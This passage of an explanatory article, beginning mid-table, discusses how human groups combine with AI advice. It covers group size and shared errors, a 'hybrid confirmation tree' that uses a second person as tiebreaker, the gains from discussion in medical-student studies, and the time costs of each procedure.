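|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 78% | 82% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 11 | 92% | 82% |

Seeing the AI's advice makes each person more accurate, so small groups do better with it. Larger groups do worse because the advice makes their members wrong about the same cases, and extra votes can't correct that. When the AI is wrong, a majority vote of eleven people is right 92 percent of the time without the advice and 8 percent of the time with it.

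The figures without advice overstate how well real groups would do, because people find some of the same cases hard even without an aid. Each extra member would therefore add less, and advice might help groups of five or more as well.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied this problem with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. They found that AI advice made people's answers more accurate but also more alike, and reduced each person's "unique human knowledge", which is what a person knows that the AI does not. In the simulation, based on the experimental data, groups with AI were far less effective than groups without it. The effect depended on group size. According to Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, smaller groups benefited from the AI, while larger ones could do worse because they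 lost unique knowledge. The table shows the same pattern, but the simulation doesn't show what happens when members talk to each other.

People who lose unique knowledge in this sense may still know the answer but defer to the AI, or they may not look closely enough to find it. Meske and colleagues see the result as a sign that people may make less effort once they have an AI. Asking people to answer before they see the advice would stop them from deferring, but it would not help much if they expected the AI to do the work.

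Fügener and colleagues also tested personalized advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups. If people receive different advice, they have less reason to make the same mistake.

### A second person as tiebreaker

People and AI can also complement each other without either seeing the other's answer. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the group's diagnoses. The researchers attribute this to people and AI making different errors.

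*Beyond AI advice* tests the hybrid confirmation tree, a simple way to combine the two. For a decision with two options, it works as follows.

1. A person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that person's answer decides it.

The tree gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and two people, but the second person judges a case only when the first disagrees with the AI. The tree therefore overturns a wrong answer from the AI only if both people reject it. This rule catches fewer of the AI's errors than either person would alone, unless hiding the advice makes people much better at rejecting wrong answers.

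The researchers used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and growths in the colon, spotting deepfake videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was right 4.45 percentage points more often than one person who received the AI's advice (interval 3.7 to 5.3 points). It was more accurate in all ten datasets, although in four of them the interval included zero.

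The tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who received explanations of the AI's answers, and less accurate in three. All three came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so the person breaking ties was almost guessing. If the judgments were independent, the tree would be right only about 70 percent of the time, much less often than the AI alone.

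A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), compares the procedure with a majority vote. In six datasets, the tree was up to 10 points more accurate and cost 28 to 44 percent less.

### Why accuracy improves while fewer AI errors are caught

The tree differs from an advised individual only in how it resolves a disagreement between the first person and the AI. The first three rows of the table come from *Beyond AI advice*, and the last is their product.

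| When the first person disagrees with the AI | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| The tiebreaker gives the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| An advised person gives the right answer | 34% | 80% |
| Effect of using the tree, per 100 cases | 7.8 more right answers | 4.3 fewer right answers |

Advised people mostly kept their own answer. This protected them when the AI was wrong, but more often it made them miss a right answer. The tiebreaker sided with the AI much more often, whether the AI was right or wrong, and the AI was right in most disagreements. The tree therefore gained about 3.5 right answers per 100 cases even though it accepted more of the AI's errors. This is somewhat less than the measured gain of 4.45 points, probably because the rates are averages over very different datasets.

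The same trade-off appears in the formulas. Let p be a person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy. Let h be the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt, and f the share of wrong opposing advice that they adopt. If people and the AI judge independently, their accuracies are

tree: pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

advised person: pa + p(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − p)a·h.

When a person and the AI disagree, a tiebreaker is right with probability p. The advised person is right with probability h if the AI is right and 1 − f if it is wrong. With h = 0.34 and f = 0.20, these probabilities are 34 and 80 percent, so a tiebreaker who is right 70 percent of the time does much better than the advised person when the AI is right and somewhat worse when it is wrong. Real tiebreakers were right only 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, which suggests that people often make mistakes on the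 same cases as an AI.

An organization that mainly wants to catch the AI's errors might prefer the advised person. Based on the table's figures, the tree's advantage disappears if accepting a wrong recommendation does about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

The rates for advised people also call for some caution. In six datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. In the other four, different people judged with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people adopted it. When everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, they set the adoption rate to zero, although nobody had opposing advice to adopt. That choice makes 34 percent too low and 80 percent too high, but it doesn't affect the comparison of overall accuracy.

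With a more persuasive aid, the trade-off could reverse. Suppose people alone are right half the time and a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time. When its advice contradicts their own judgment, people adopt it 90 percent of the time if it is correct and 80 percent of the time if it is wrong. An advised person would correct only 10 percent of the chatbot's errors, compared with 25 percent for the tree, but would be right 78 percent of the time overall, compared with 65 percent for the tree.

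### What a real tiebreaker might do differently

For each case in these ten datasets, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice. When the first person disagreed with the AI, the researchers used the second person's existing answer, so nobody made a new judgment to break the tie. This is a good way to estimate the result of combining answers mechanically, but it can't show how people would behave if they knew they were part of the tree.

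In a workplace, the first person would know that their mistake gets through only if the AI or the tiebreaker makes the same one. This could encourage loafing, as sharing the task did in the Berlin experiments. If people are right 70 percent of the time alone and the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a gain of 4.45 points would disappear once each person's accuracy fell to about 64 percent.

The tiebreaker could instead work harder, knowing that disputed cases are difficult and that their answer will decide them. The tree also records each person's answer separately, so managers could give individual feedback, which prevented the loss of effort in one of the Berlin experiments. But the tiebreaker's judgment is independent of the advice only if they don't learn which answer came from the AI.

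The tree also used more people than the advised individual it was compared with, averaging between 1.20 and 1.49 per case depending on the dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from the second person rather than from hiding the advice. The researchers could test this with their existing data by adding a second advised person whenever the first rejects the AI's answer. If that procedure did as well as the tree, separate judgments would matter less than they seem to.

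The result depends heavily on the tiebreaker's skill. In the six datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the researchers divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The tree beat AI advice by about 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill, when the tiebreaker came from the top third, but did 1 to 3 points worse than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the bottom third. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and ask a senior doctor only about the disagreements.

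### What discussion can add

A vote combines people's answers but not their reasons. If only one of a panel's four members notices that the AI's risk score is based on the wrong person's records, the others would outvote her, but in a discussion she could show them the file.

*Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) compared discussion with voting among medical students. Ten groups of three answered 42 two-option medical questions. Students first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then discussed the questions in a group chat without AI and answered again, but did not have to agree. Another 30 students answered twice without discussion.

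| Share of correct answers | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Students who discussed the questions | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| Majority vote in each group | 78.6% | 85.5% |
| Best student or students in each group | 80.3% | 85.3% |
| Students without discussion | 76.6% | 77.3% |

Taking the majority of each group's first answers would have made groups about 3 points more accurate than the average student. Discussion added another 7 points to the majority's accuracy. Answering a second time can't alone explain this gain, because students who answered twice without discussion barely improved.

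Part of the benefit may come from what Sheffer and colleagues call knowledge-certainty diversity. A group has it when one member tends to be right about the questions on which another is unsure. Fully confident students who disagreed with the other two members of their group were right on 20 of 28 questions. Less confident dissenters were usually wrong. Always following fully confident dissenters would have added 12 correct answers across the 420 questions, a gain of 2.9 percentage points.

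The researchers calculated that a mechanical rule based on everyone's confidence could have gained 5.7 points, nearly as much as the discussion did. But they chose the rule after seeing which answers were right, and an organization would need past results to design one. The students needed no such data, and they may also have learned from each other's reasons. Still, ten groups are too few to show whether discussion beats the best rule.

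Discussion helps less when members know the same things and are unsure about the same questions. In the same study, the language models within each group of three had almost no differences of this kind, and discussion raised the accuracy of their majority answer only from 78.0 to 78.5 percent. The study's measure of these differences is not yet much use for choosing teams, because it explained only about 9 percent of the variation in how much individual pairs and groups gained.

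The student groups had no AI advice, so their results don't show whether discussion catches an aid's errors. Confidence helped these groups identify who was right, but it could be a weaker signal when everyone has read the same convincing answer. In the experiments on film details, access to an AI that was almost always wrong made people much more confident.

Another of the experiments paired 30 students with GPT-4 Turbo. Each partner answered alone, and then they discussed questions the student had chosen. After discussion, the less accurate partner's accuracy rose from 52.6 to 81.5 percent and the more accurate partner's from 76.8 to 82.7 percent. But discussion can also remove a disagreement that would have revealed an error. In one conversation, the student was right at first and the model was wrong but fully confident. The student adopted the model's answer and became more confident.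 A record of their first answers would still have shown that the case needed checking.

### The cost in people's time

The table compares the time needed for 100 cases if each judgment takes a person five minutes and each group discussion takes four. It uses the tree's average disagreement rate across the ten datasets (34 percent) and the share of questions on which the student groups were split (52 percent).

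| Procedure | People's total time |
|---|---|
| One person judges with AI advice | 8 hours |
| One person and the AI judge separately, with a tiebreaker | 11 hours |
| Three people judge separately and vote | 25 hours |
| Three people judge separately and discuss only split cases | 35 hours |
| Three people judge separately and discuss every case | 45 hours |

Discussing only the split cases saves ten hours, but it leaves uncorrected any errors that all three people made separately. Some breast-screening programmes similarly discuss only the mammograms on which the two readers disagree.

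An organization that uses the tree could have the two people discuss each disagreement with the AI instead of letting the second person decide alone. If each discussion took four minutes, discussing 34 cases would add about four and a half hours of the two people's combined time. In the ten datasets, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases. The first person disagreed with it in about 13 of those, and the second person corrected about six. Discussion could correct at most 13, because the other ten errors never reach the second person. None of these studies tested how many it would correct.
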